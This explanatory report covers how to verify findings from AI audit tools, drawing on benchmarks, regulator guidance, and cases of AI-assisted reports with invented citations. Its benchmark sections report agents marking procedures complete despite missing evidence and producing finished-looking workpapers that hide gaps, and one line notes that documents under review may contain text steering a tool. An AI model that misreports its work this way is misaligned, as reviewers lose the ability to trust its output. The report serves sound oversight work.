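# How to verify what AI audit tools find in an organisation's data

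## What AI audit tools do and what a finding is

An AI audit tool is software that uses machine learning or a language model to review an organisation's data and report possible problems. The data may be a ledger, a folder of contracts, a year of board minutes or the messages in a shared inbox. A *finding* is a claim in the tool's output that something specific in the data is wrong, risky or against a rule. Organisations want these tools because software can check every item, while a person has time only for a sample. This also makes the findings hard to judge, because the manager or auditor who receives them has usually not read the records they concern.

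How much checking a finding needs depends partly on who will use it. An external auditor works for an outside firm and gives shareholders and lenders an opinion on a company's accounts that they can rely on. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), a set of test tasks for AI systems, describes the job as examining whether sufficient evidence supports the reported figures and whether the figures are accurate within a tolerance. To check revenue, for instance, an auditor may *vouch* a recorded sale, which means tracing it back to the customer's order, the invoice and the shipping confirmation.

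An internal auditor serves the organisation but is independent of the managers who run it. The *Statements of Position* of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, place internal audit in an independent "third line" that gives the board objective assurance. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, by the accounting firm CRI, describes the first line as managers, who own and manage risk day to day, and the second as specialist risk functions, which advise, monitor and challenge them. A manager's own review belongs to the first line. A head of accounts payable who runs a tool over the department's payments can act on the results the same afternoon, but is reviewing work he or she is responsible for, so outsiders would have little reason to take the results as assurance. External auditors, internal auditors and managers might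 all use the same software, but professional rules bind the auditors much more tightly.

### Scorers, document readers and agents

A *scorer* ranks the transactions in a table from most to least unusual. *AI in audit* (2025), published by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, describes an invented example. An audit firm is looking for fraud in a retailer's journals, which are entries in the general ledger. Each journal has a date, a time, the name of the person who posted it, a description, a value and account references. A model rates how unusual each journal is compared with the rest. Fixed rules also pass or fail each journal, for example on whether it joins two accounts that rarely belong together. The tool combines these results using weights chosen by the firm, and the audit team must follow up every journal that scores above a threshold. A high score means only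 that a journal is unusual compared with the others, so the firm also wants the tool to show which features made it unusual.

A *document reader* takes in text and produces extracts, summaries or judgements about it. It is built around a language model, a system that produces text from patterns it has learned in a very large body of writing. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) describes one that reviews sales contracts. The software first cuts the contracts into indexed pieces. The model then pulls out passages that may signal risk, such as a refund clause or a contingent payment. Some passages are clear as they stand. Others need a judgement, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer all at once or over time, and the model evaluates these under separate instructions. An ordinary calculation turns the results into a risk score, and the auditor tests the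 sample of contracts that score above a threshold. This document reader therefore also does the job of a scorer, which shows that the kinds of tool can overlap.

An *agent* takes a goal and a set of files and works towards the goal in several steps, with some freedom to choose what to open or do next. In the tests that Huang and colleagues built, an agent gets the files for the audit of a synthetic company, 179 on average, including planning documents, the client's records and evidence from third parties. It also gets a blank *workpaper*, the document in which an auditor records procedures, evidence and conclusions. Here the workpaper is a spreadsheet template with instructions, which the agent fills in and returns. Firms usually give this work to junior staff. A completed workpaper contains many more claims than a ranked list, and it looks finished even if the agent followed the wrong procedures.

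### How far use has gone

Most internal auditors now use AI for something, but far fewer use it to test records. Gartner (2026), a business research company, polled 743 audit professionals during a webinar and reported that 93% of audit leaders used AI in some way. In the same poll, 60% of respondents used it to draft audit issues, ratings or reports, and 30% used it for audit testing, where an error changes the conclusion and not just the wording. The 30% may overstate how many people let a tool judge records, because ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* describes that category as also including scripting code for audits.

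Organised use is even less common. Gartner (2026) reported in September that 15% of audit functions had defined, organised uses of AI, while about half of respondents reported individual, ad hoc use. According to Help Net Security's *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet*, the 15% have formal use cases and run them routinely in audits, and another 12% are piloting some. The most common obstacle, named by 48% of respondents, was unclear expectations about how to use the tools.

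People who attend a research company's webinar are not a random sample of their profession, so the exact percentages may not hold for the profession as a whole. But a separate survey supports the same conclusion. In late 2025, the IIA and the software company AuditBoard asked senior internal audit leaders in North America about their use of AI at each stage of their work. 35% reported extensive use in planning. In fieldwork, where auditors gather and test evidence, 19% reported extensive use and another 39% reported occasional use.

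The large external audit firms are going further. The Paypers' *EY rolls out agentic AI in global and MENA audit practice* reports that EY has added agents to the platform it uses to run 160,000 audits and expects the technology to support every audit activity by 2028. The 160,000 figure describes where the agents are available and doesn't measure how much of each audit they do.

KPMG's Project Exponential is the fullest trial of a whole audit by AI made public in Britain. The Irish Times reported that the firm set more than 100 AI agents to review the financial statements of an unnamed company in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized companies listed in London, while its accountants carried out the ordinary audit. The agents gathered and analysed data, documented the work and drafted conclusions. Staff set the objectives, supplied information about the business and its previous audits, checked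 the work periodically and challenged the conclusions. Cath Burnet, who heads KPMG's UK audit practice, said that the AI went much deeper than the regular team in several cases and sometimes asked "better questions". In one area, an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents, and a human had to step in. An audit partner signed off the experimental audit, but KPMG did not rely on that audit when signing off the real accounts.

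The claim of "better questions" is hard to assess because KPMG built the system, assessed it and hopes to offer such audits to clients, and the published account doesn't include a count of how many of the agents' conclusions held up. A good question is valuable because it helps an auditor decide where to look, but the auditor still has to investigate to reach a correct finding. The trial does show that agents can now work through all the phases of a large audit with people directing them. KPMG plans to extend it to as many as 20 larger audits. Like KPMG, its rival PwC has run parallel audits without relying on the results.

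### The parts of a finding

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A manufacturer made 120,000 payments to suppliers last year. Its internal audit team gives an AI audit tool the payment ledger, scanned invoices, purchase orders and supplier contracts, and asks it to flag every payment that looks wrong, risky or against the company's purchasing rules. These payments are the *population*, all the items the tool has to review. The tool flags 600 of them, one in 200, with a short written reason for each, and leaves 119,400 unflagged. One of the 600 concerns a packaging supplier. According to the tool's output, the company paid the same £18,400 invoice on 3 March and again on 17 March.

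The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines a finding as the determination that a gap exists between the criteria (how things should be) and the condition (how they are). An auditor makes that determination. The tool's output is a claim that such a gap exists, so the profession would not yet call it a finding. Here, "finding" means that claim, whether right or wrong.

The packaging finding has four parts. The claim is that the company paid one invoice twice. The records cited for it are two lines in the ledger and a scanned invoice. The inference from the records to the claim is that two payments with the same supplier, amount and invoice number must be a duplicate. The scope is the set of files the tool actually searched. Any of these parts can be faulty while the other three are fine.

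A language model may cite a ledger line that does not exist, or cite a real one and misstate its contents. The FRC calls the first error a hallucination and the second a distortion. A record can also be genuine and correctly quoted but still be weak evidence. When auditors reviewed the workpapers that Huang and colleagues had collected, they found agents vouching customers' debts to a list of cash receipts prepared by the client, when the proper source was a bank statement. The amounts might well agree, but that proves rather little because the list comes from the company under audit.

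An inference can be wrong even when the transactions behind it are genuine. In the FRC's journals case, the model marks some entries as unusual because their values are uncommon for journals with that description posted at that time of day. The audit team checks these entries and finds the values correct. The other journals with the same description, which the tool passed over, might therefore be the risky ones, so the team examines those too and finds that someone recorded the descriptions wrongly. All the transactions were genuine. The model had correctly measured how unusual the values were, but the cause was innocent. In the payments example, the packaging supplier might restart its invoice numbers each month, so that two real deliveries share a number and a price.

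Failures of scope are harder to notice because the finding contains no sign of the missing file. Huang and colleagues report that agents repeatedly opened the most obvious document, failed to see the detail they needed there and concluded that it was unavailable. One agent read a summary schedule of shipments around the year end when the answer was in the full shipping log. Similarly, the packaging supplier might have refunded the second £18,400 payment in April through a credit note in a folder that the tool never opened. The company would still have paid twice, but it would have nothing left to recover.

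People can misjudge a tool's scope even when the tool works correctly. The FRC gives the example of a tool that checks contracts for leases and summarises any it finds. An auditor who mistakes the output for a summary of the whole contract may never look for other obligations that belong in the accounts, wrongly assuming that the tool would have reported them.

Finally, the claim can be stronger than the inference allows. Suppose the tool had labelled the packaging payment "fraud". The IIA's definition of fraud requires an intentional act, and two ledger lines and an invoice can show that money went out twice without showing intent.

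A claim can also be true when the reasoning behind it is bad. If the tool cited the wrong invoice for a double payment that happened to be real, an auditor who confirmed only the double payment would recover the £18,400 but would not learn whether the other 599 findings are reliable.

### Precision, recall and independent verification

Two measures matter most for a batch of findings. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are real problems, and *recall* is the share of all real problems that the tool flagged. A flagged item that turns out to be in order is a *false alarm*. Low precision means many false alarms and wasted hours, while low recall means problems stay in the accounts. Either measure alone is easy to satisfy. A tool that correctly flagged a single payment would have perfect precision but might miss hundreds of other problems. Flagging all 120,000 payments would give perfect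 recall, but the tool would be useless. Auditors can calculate precision by checking the 600 flagged payments. To calculate recall, they would also need to know how many problems are among the 119,400 payments the tool didn't flag. Checking all of those would defeat the purpose of having the tool, so auditors use sampling.

Checking a payment means gathering *audit evidence*, which is information that an auditor has tested through audit procedures and uses to support a conclusion. Detail and citations alone do not make the tool's sentence about the packaging invoice audit evidence. A tool's output can become audit evidence, but the FRC expects an auditor who relies on it as evidence to evaluate the quantity and quality of the evidence obtained, as well as the tool's reliability.

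*Independent verification* is checking a claim with evidence, a method or a person that does not depend on the tool that made the claim. For the packaging payment, independent evidence would be the bank statement or the supplier's record of what it received. The tool read neither of these, so a mistake in the ledger could not carry over into them.

Another method might be a simple database query that lists every pair of payments with the same supplier, invoice number and amount. The firm in the FRC's journals case runs fixed rules alongside its model for a similar reason. The model flags entries that are unusual relative to the population, so it may miss transactions that staff consistently post to an unusual account. A rule that names suspect account combinations can catch them. However, errors in the ledger still affect a second method applied to the same data, and a mistyped invoice number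 would cause errors in the query as easily as in the tool.

A second reviewer helps to the extent that they form their own view. The FRC suggests that reviewers may do this, for example by reading the source material behind a summary, and then compare their view with some or all of the tool's output. A colleague who starts from the tool's written reason and looks for confirmation is more prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. Asking the tool whether it is sure does not bring in other evidence, another method or another person, because the reply comes from the system that made the claim.

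Auditors already use "independence" in another sense. The IIA uses it to mean freedom from conditions that may impair an internal audit function's ability to do its work without bias, such as pressure from the managers whose department is under review. An internal auditor can be fully independent in this sense and still rely entirely on the tool to determine whether the company paid the packaging supplier twice.

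## How often the tools are wrong, and in what ways

The most detailed public test of AI on audit work is FinancialAuditBench, which Huang and colleagues released in September 2026. It has 90 tasks about six synthetic companies in manufacturing and staffing services. In 45, an agent fills in a blank workpaper from a company's files. In the other 45, it reviews a workpaper that another model has filled in and corrects any errors. The workpapers cover eight areas, including cash, debt, revenue and accounts payable (what a company owes its suppliers). The researchers ran each of the eleven models eight times on every blank-workpaper task, for a total of 3,960 runs.

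Licensed auditors prepared or reviewed a reference answer for each workpaper. Grading compares an agent's version with the reference on about ten points, such as whether a particular transaction appears with the right amount or whether the conclusion is correct. The partial score is the share of these checks that a workpaper satisfies. Under the strict score, a workpaper passes only if it satisfies every check. Senior auditors review their juniors' work in much the same way, checking selected points rather than redoing everything. A workpaper can therefore pass and still contain errors that none of the checks covered.

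In the main comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, satisfying 95.84% of the checks and passing 69.17% of its attempts. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest pass rate, 27.50%, but satisfied 87.88% of the checks.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 23.61% of its attempts at the lowest level of reasoning effort, which controls how much computation a model uses before it answers. At the highest level it passed 71.11%, slightly more than Opus 5.5 did in the main comparison, and the cost per workpaper rose from $1.32 to $8.27. A buyer who knows which model an audit tool uses, but not its settings, can therefore infer little about how often the tool will be wrong.

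The agents were completing set procedures, not searching a population for problems, so these figures don't measure precision or recall. They also don't show that people do better, because the researchers didn't estimate how often human auditors would pass. Most of the authors work for Modus Audit, which supported the research, and the two lead authors did their part while working there. As an audit business, Modus could benefit from the paper's conclusion that agents are useful but still need professional oversight. However, the authors published all the tasks and the grading code, so others can repeat the test.

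### From single checks to whole workpapers

A workpaper has about ten checks, so a model that gets 96% of checks right can still make mistakes in many workpapers. If each check has a 96% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.96^10, or about 66%. About two workpapers in three would pass, which is close to what Opus 5.5 achieved. The reviewer doesn't know in advance which workpapers contain errors or where the errors are, so one mistake can require almost as much checking as several.

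The same arithmetic applies to the invented payments review. Suppose each of the tool's 600 findings states four facts (supplier, amount, date and invoice number) and each fact has an independent 96% chance of being right. About 90 findings would contain at least one wrong fact. Not all of these would be false alarms, because a payment can be a genuine duplicate even if the tool has misread its date.

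Opus 5.5 passed all eight attempts on 20 of the 45 tasks (44.44%) and failed all eight on six. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model with a 69% pass rate would pass all eight on about 5% of tasks (0.69⁸), or two or three of the 45. The chance of it failing all eight on any of the 45 tasks would be below 1%.

The failures therefore cluster on particular tasks, and rerunning the tool will not remove them. On the six hardest tasks, all eight attempts failed. On the 19 tasks with mixed results, Opus 5.5 passed about 59% of its attempts, so a rerun could replace a bad workpaper with a good one or do the reverse, and someone would still have to work out which one was good.

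Much of the clustering is by audit area. Averaged over all eleven models, the pass rate was 94.51% for checking that the journal entries were complete, 68.18% for accounts payable, 7.58% for revenue and 4.17% for accounts receivable, which is what customers owe the company. A tool's average score is therefore a poor predictor of how it will do on a particular job. In the payments review, the tool might be right about nearly every simple duplicate and wrong about nearly every payment that involves a credit note. A manager who checked only simple duplicates would then trust it far too much.

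### Four recurring failures

Auditors compared the agents' workpapers with the reference versions and redid some of the procedures to find out why the agents failed. They identified four recurring kinds of error but did not publish counts of each.

One type of error was making a change without accounting for its effects. For example, an agent would add supporting figures to a table, and the column total would wrongly include them. In the payments review, a tool might list both an £18,400 invoice and the two deliveries that make it up, and then report £36,800 of spending. Each line would be correct, so a reviewer who checked only the lines against their documents would miss the error.

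Another was insufficient retrieval, as with the agent that never opened the full shipping log. The third was poor judgement about sources, as when agents vouched customers' debts to the client's own list of cash receipts. An employee who invented a receipt might also have added it to that list. In the packaging case, suppose the accounts payable team keeps a spreadsheet that marks the second £18,400 as refunded. A tool that closed the finding because of the spreadsheet would be relying on the department whose payments it was reviewing. A bank statement showing £18,400 coming back would be much stronger evidence, because the bank produces it from its own records.

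The fourth failure was that agents completed items they should have left open. Some procedures examine events after the year end, such as a large customer going bankrupt in January, because these events can affect the accounts. In some tasks the files for that later period were missing, and the agents should have recorded that the procedure could not be carried out as designed. Instead, they performed it on transactions from the year under audit and documented that work. The resulting workpaper had entries in the right places but did not show that the required evidence was missing.

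This last failure is especially serious for anyone who relies on a tool's report. If the credit notes for April are missing from the files, "no refund found" is literally true, but the manager may then demand money that the supplier has already returned. The report should have said that the tool had no credit notes for April.

The published scores probably understate this problem. Huang and colleagues did not grade the parts of workpapers affected by missing or flawed information, to avoid penalising agents for faults in the synthetic files. Real client files are often incomplete, and auditors spend part of their time asking for what is missing, which the agents in the test could not do.

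In its guidance, the FRC treats overconfident conclusions as a form of faulty reasoning and suggests instructing a tool to report uncertainty. In its hypothetical example of contract review, the model must refer a contract for human judgement when its confidence is low, and the firm checks that it does so by testing it on deliberately ambiguous contracts. Such tests are worth running because the instruction helps only if the model can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong.

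### When an agent corrects the work

In the 45 review tasks, ten models each received the same completed workpapers, drawn at random from the main experiment, along with the supporting files. Before review, 28.89% of the workpapers passed. Opus 5.5 made the largest improvement, raising the share to 62.22%. GPT-6 Astra, at the medium effort setting, raised it only to 33.33%. Every model improved the average, but some workpapers scored lower after review.

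The best model's review was clearly useful because it more than doubled the number of sound workpapers, but 17 of the 45 still failed after its corrections. The 62.22% that passed is slightly below the 69.17% that Opus 5.5 achieved when it started from blank templates, although the gap is about three workpapers and each model reviewed each workpaper only once. Anyone who wants to use one model to check another would also need to know whether the two tend to miss the same errors.

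The human reviewer's job also depends on how clearly the agent writes. According to Huang and colleagues, agents wrote at length about how they had reached an answer but were less clear about what the evidence showed and how it affected the conclusion. They also tended to write in fragments and format cells badly. The median run took seven to twelve minutes, depending on the area, while auditors estimated that a person would need two to twelve hours to produce the same workpapers. But those estimates leave out senior review and any corrections that follow, so the actual time saved is unknown.

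### Harder bookkeeping

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores on bookkeeping. The company Mercor built the test with Ramp, which has its own accounting agent. The 160 tasks cover month-end work at ten synthetic companies, including reconciling accounts, posting transactions and explaining differences from budget. The best of nine models, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the criteria and fully passed 9.5% of its attempts. No model passed all eight runs on more than 2.6% of the tasks, and on 58% of the tasks no model passed any run.

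The low scores are partly due to task selection. The authors began with 599 candidate tasks, on which leading models scored consistently high, and kept the companies on whose tasks three of those models scored lowest. The choice of tasks can matter a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 44.17% of its attempts on FinancialAuditBench at medium effort but only 8.4% on APEX-Accounting at maximum effort. Neither number is a general error rate for AI in accounting. APEX-Accounting does show that these models still cannot do some bookkeeping that looks ordinary, and that an organisation may not be able to tell from the request which tasks those are.

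In the one failure published in detail, a model had to reconcile a law firm's record of client cost advances, which are sums the firm spends on a client's case and expects to recover. The firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 of fees for contract lawyers as an ordinary expense. The model found the relevant bills but never opened the document that authorised the firm to recover them. It reported that the record of advances and the matching ledger account agreed, both at zero, and that the ledger needed no adjustment. They agreed because the $23,500 was missing from both. The model did catch a $2,950 labelling error, which could easily have made its report look thorough.

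When Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models, reasoning failures made up 59% to 79% of each model's total. Often a model opened the right documents and calculated the right intermediate figures, but used the wrong basis or authority for the final step. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. The report was real and relevant, but the director had no power to give that permission. A reviewer who only checked that the cited report existed would have missed the error.

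Like the FinancialAuditBench grading, this test provides little information about missing evidence. It excludes 24 tasks in which the right response was to refuse or ask for clarification, because such tasks were few and would have needed a person to answer the model's questions.

### Fraud and facts left out of the text

Fraud is harder to test for because the people responsible try to make the records look normal. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses material from companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had penalised over their accounts. One task gave models 294 passages from company reports and asked whether each was misleading. GPT-5.5 flagged 4.1% of them, and the best model, a reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen, flagged 24.5%.

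All 294 passages were misleading, so these figures measure recall, not the rate of false alarms. A program that answered "misleading" every time would have scored 100%. A similar problem affected another task, which gave models the original and corrected figures for 34 cases and asked whether management had explained the change correctly. Management's explanation was wrong in all 34, and every model identified at least 97% of them, but the models' own explanations often failed to name the real cause. The models may have inferred from the corrected figures alone that something was wrong.

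The models that read the 294 passages had no such help. One passage, from the newspaper company Tribune, reported that revenue rose 2% in 2002 and credited several parts of the business, but did not mention that two of the company's newspapers had inflated their circulation figures. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged the passage not misleading. Liu and colleagues describe a similar weakness in GPT-5.5 as "omission blindness", meaning that the model checked for false statements but not for missing disclosures. That may be right, but a human expert who saw only the Tribune passage could not have discovered the circulation fraud either. The result is better evidence about reading a document in isolation than about a tool with access to a company's full records.

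The models reached some correct answers for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both flagged a passage from Premier Financial Bancorp because it gave total assets of $62 million but loans of $332 million, which cannot both be right. The actual fraud involved fictitious loans and hidden loan losses, so an investigator who followed the models' reasoning would have started by looking into a possible typing error.

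An older study, *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), found a similar gap between noticing a problem and understanding it. The researchers inserted errors into large companies' financial statements and gave each statement to a model with matching transaction records. In the samples with no error or a single error, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 correctly judged whether every statement contained an error. With a single error, GPT-4 found the entry containing it 73.7% of the time and gave the right accounting standard as its first choice 26.2% of the time. It completed every stage, including a corrected statement, in only 4.1% of cases. These models are several generations old, so the percentages don't describe current ones. Some caution is also warranted about the perfect detection score, because the researchers used GPT-4 to create the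 errors that it later had to find.

Taken with the Tribune case, the study suggests that detection depends heavily on which files the tool has. A mismatch between a statement and the transactions beside it is much easier to detect than an omission from a plausible statement. In the payments review, the tool has a good chance of finding two ledger lines for one invoice. It is much less likely to discover that a supplier belongs to the purchasing manager's brother if no file records the relationship.

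### Five deficiencies to look for

The FRC sorts the faults in a language model's output into five categories, which can serve as a checklist for reading a report. The list is not a count of errors from real audits. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the guidance codifies good practice and is not a response to quality problems the regulator had identified. The examples below come from the invented payments review.

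| Deficiency | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model has fabricated information | The finding cites an invoice that does not exist |
| Omission | The output lacks information it should include | The finding leaves out a credit note that cancels the second payment |
| Distortion | The output misrepresents the meaning, emphasis or implications of information | A contract allows late fees in some cases, and the tool reports that it always requires them |
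| Faulty reasoning | The argument or conclusion is illogical or lacks support | The tool infers fraud from two payments of the same amount |
| Inconsistency | The output contradicts itself, or contradicts earlier output without a good reason | The summary gives 600 flagged payments and the attached list has 587 |

One error can belong to several categories. In the case of the law firm's missing $23,500, the model left out a crucial document, which is an omission, and took two zero balances as proof that nothing was wrong, which is faulty reasoning.

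Some types of error are also easier to spot than others. An inconsistency may be visible in the report itself, and anyone who tries to open a hallucinated invoice will find that it doesn't exist. Omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to know what the source contains. In the FRC's invented example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the firm still requires the auditor to read the minutes, partly because it doubts that current models would be consistent enough without that step.

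Some errors begin outside the language model. Software that turns a scanned invoice into text may read £18,400 as £13,400, and the model may then reason correctly from the wrong amount. An out-of-date supplier list can cause the same kind of error. The documents under review may also contain text that steers the tool towards a particular answer.

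## Checking one finding against the records

One of the 600 findings in the invented payments review concerns a haulage firm. According to the tool's output, the company paid the haulier's invoice for £48,200 on 9 May and again on 23 May, and can recover £48,200. The tool cites two lines in the payment ledger and quotes both correctly. But the finding is false, because the haulier refunded the second payment on 14 June. A clerk entered the refund in the receipts ledger, which nobody had given to the tool.

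An auditor or manager can check a finding like this in seven steps:

1. Restate the finding as a claim that could turn out to be false.
2. Open each cited record in the system it came from, not in the tool.
3. Vouch the claim to evidence from outside the organisation, where such evidence exists.
4. Recompute every figure.
5. Search for records that would contradict the claim.
6. Ask the people who know the transaction.
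7. Record the result, the evidence for it and anything left unchecked.

The search for contradicting records is what catches the refund. The steps before it could easily make the false finding look more solid.

### Working through the £48,200 finding

Tools sometimes produce findings too vague to disprove, such as "Possible duplicate payment." The auditor might rewrite this one as "The company paid this invoice twice, and the haulier owes £48,200 because it has not refunded or credited the second payment." A refund would disprove that claim, but not the narrower claim that the company paid twice.

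The auditor then opens the two ledger lines in the accounting system. The text on the tool's screen may come from an old copy of the ledger or from the language model itself, so the auditor is testing that text too. The accounting system may also hold details that the tool's copy lacks, such as a later reversal. Hom (2026), in *AI Output*, similarly advises internal auditors to ask an AI system for its sources and open those sources themselves. Here both lines match.

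For outside evidence, the auditor gets the May bank statement, which shows £48,200 leaving the account on both dates. This is strong evidence of two payments, but it can't show whether money came back in June. An auditor who stopped here would have used independent evidence to confirm a false finding. A statement running to the end of June would have shown the refund, so the auditor should choose a period that covers when a correction would have appeared, not just the dates in the finding.

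The company paid £96,400 against an invoice for £48,200, and even arithmetic this easy needs checking. Stanciuc (2026), in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*, describes a A$166,000 study of university mergers that Deloitte wrote for the government of Western Australia, using generative AI to help gather research, summarise and proofread. The study contained invented references and wrong totals. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors* reports that the total for a high-cost merger of two universities was A$399 million, although the two amounts being added, A$514 million and A$145 million, come to A$659 million. For a low-cost merger of all three, the total was A$823 million, although A$396 million and A$116 million come to A$512 million.

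These errors made the more expensive option appear to cost less than half as much as the other. It isn't clear whether software or a person made them, but anyone with a calculator could have caught them. The state government said it had been told that the errors did not affect the modelling or findings. It still suspended Deloitte from most state government contracts for three months, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

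The auditor looks for records that would exist if the claim were false. A refund would appear in the receipts ledger and on a bank statement. If the haulier had cancelled the charge, there would be a credit note. If the second payment was for a second delivery, there should be another order and a delivery note. The auditor searches for each of these by amount as well as by name, because a clerk may have entered the haulier's name differently. The receipts ledger shows £48,200 arriving on 14 June, and the June bank statement confirms it. The auditor also checks the payment reference, since a refund of the same amount could relate to another invoice.

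A conversation with the accounts payable clerk might have led to the refund sooner. Staff often know which ledger to look in, or that a supplier rang up about a mistake. But the clerk may misremember or have caused the error, so the auditor still needs the document. If the finding suggests fraud, the auditor may have to delay the conversation, because it could warn someone who can alter the records.

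People outside the organisation can be just as useful for checking a finding. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*, reported that KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after several organisations said its claims about their use of AI were untrue. KPMG could have learned this by asking them before publication.

Finally, the auditor records that the haulier refunded the second payment, and lists the ledger entry and bank statement that prove it. The record should also say that the company did pay twice, because the auditor has not yet checked why the payment system accepted the same invoice a second time. The same weakness could let through another duplicate payment that the supplier doesn't refund. An article on Mondaq recommends keeping the inputs, prompts and outputs for any work that AI supports. A colleague can use these and the evidence to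 *reperform* the check, which means repeating it to see whether the result is the same.

A note that someone "agreed to source" is of little use without that detail. The Straits Times' *Australian regulator finds more suspected audit misconduct at Big Four firms* reports on a review of 558 complaints about audit work at the four largest firms, 35 of which raised questions about the conduct of an audit or the misuse of client information. The most common concerns were that staff had falsified work, documented it inaccurately or recorded it without adequate evidence. These complaints are a reason to keep records that another person can check, though they don't prove misconduct.

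### Three tests of a citation

A citation needs three separate checks: whether the record exists, whether it matches the finding's description of it, and whether it is enough to support the conclusion. The haulage finding passes the first two but fails the third. The conclusion was that the haulier owed money, but the two ledger lines cited show only that the company made two payments.

Australian government records document one failure of the existence test in unusual detail. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the computer system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. The 237-page report was part of a contract worth A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that the report cited a book he was sure his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford had never written, according to an Associated Press story in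 Castanet, *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. Rudge found up to 20 errors in all.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (freedom of information) include a journalist's enquiry about the references. Crawford had confirmed that two of the books attributed to her did not exist, and an article attributed to another academic, Carolyn Adams, did not appear to exist either. Further correspondence in the documents concerns a statement that Deloitte had attributed to a federal judge. The report cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order, but the journalist said the order had no such paragraphs. Rudge considered this the more serious error because the department relied on the report to understand whether it was complying with the law.

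Deloitte explained what happened in a letter in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*. After completing the review, its staff used ChatGPT and an in-house tool to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. They supplied the full list of sources along with the draft citations, but the output still contained invented works. Staff corrected some errors but missed others. They may have checked the output too lightly because formatting references looks like clerical work. The in-house tool ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Those models are now old, but similar cases continued to come to light in 2026.

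There was an opportunity to look harder three days before the report's final date, when a department official sent Deloitte a list of "initial formatting issues" that included broken links in the footnotes. A citation with a broken link fails the existence test until someone finds the document elsewhere. However, the invented books and the Adams article had no links in the published references, so someone would have had to search for their titles to catch them.

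After the journalist's first enquiry, Deloitte drafted a reply stating that the content of each referenced article was accurate and that a few titles did not fully match their sources. Some of the works did not exist, so the reply could not have been true of them. The department later checked the references itself and marked each one "Accurate" or "Review required". Its notes mostly cover titles, authors, dates and links, so a source marked "Accurate" may still not support the sentence it accompanies.

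The department's checkers were also somewhat inconsistent. Deloitte's report cited an ombudsman's report as number 3 of 2017, when it was number 2. The checkers caught the mistake in three footnotes but marked the same citation as accurate in two others. When a source appears many times, it is safer to verify its details once and apply the result to every citation.

The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Finance officials confirmed a refund of A$97,587, or about 22% of the contract, according to the Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department and accepted that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The revised version came out in October 2025, and the page for the Department of Employment and Workplace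 Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another set of corrections in February 2026.

Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations. That may be right about its analysis of the computer code, which did not depend on academic articles. But people who read the original could not tell which conclusions, if any, depended on the invented sources. Replacement sources also need checking. The department's table lists the missing Adams article on social security beside a Deloitte reference to a real Adams article about the structure of the information commissioner's office. Someone would still have to show that the real article supports the original sentence.

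A quick check can also miss invented references when they are rare. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* reports that researchers found 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency. A reader who checked ten of those footnotes at random would have had about a 58% chance of finding no errors. Errors were much more common in KPMG's publication on AI agents, where the company GPTZero found that only 5 of 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources, according to TechRadar's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*. GPTZero benefits from finding such errors because it sells tools to detect them, but anyone can repeat the check by looking up the sources.

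A citation can point to a real record and still misrepresent it. Dagens PS's *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, a Swedish news article, describes an Accenture report that placed Ghana 47th in a 2023 index of governments' readiness for AI. The index placed Ghana 141st. Accenture blamed human error and denied that AI had invented anything. Anyone who opens the index can see the mistake, whatever its cause.

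The content test can also lead to a dispute. The Deloitte report cited an article by the legal scholar Terry Carney under the wrong title and used it to support a modular design for the welfare system. According to the journalist's enquiry, the real article argued against "excessive restricted conditionality", or overly rigid conditions on benefits. Deloitte replied that the conflict was largely academic, because modular software could make the system more flexible. It might, but that is Deloitte's own argument, and the citation fails if Carney's article is merely compatible with the argument and doesn't support it.

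### Why some evidence is stronger

The sufficiency test depends on how strong the evidence is as well as what it covers. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the haulier returned the £48,200. The table lists some possible evidence, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence of the refund | Why it is stronger or weaker |
|---|---|
| A bank statement that the auditor downloads from the bank | The bank produced it, and no employee handled it on the way |
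| A statement of account that the haulier sends directly to the auditor | An outsider produced it, but the haulier has an interest in the answer |
| The same statement, forwarded by accounts payable | An employee could have altered it or sent an old version |
| The entry in the receipts ledger | The company's own staff typed it in |
| The clerk's recollection | Memory is unreliable, and the clerk may have made the original mistake |

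Evidence is generally stronger when the person who created it had direct knowledge and little reason to mislead, and when nobody with such a reason could have changed it afterwards. Crawford's statement about her own books was strong evidence because an author knows what she has published. An original is better than a copy because every round of copying is another chance for error or alteration.

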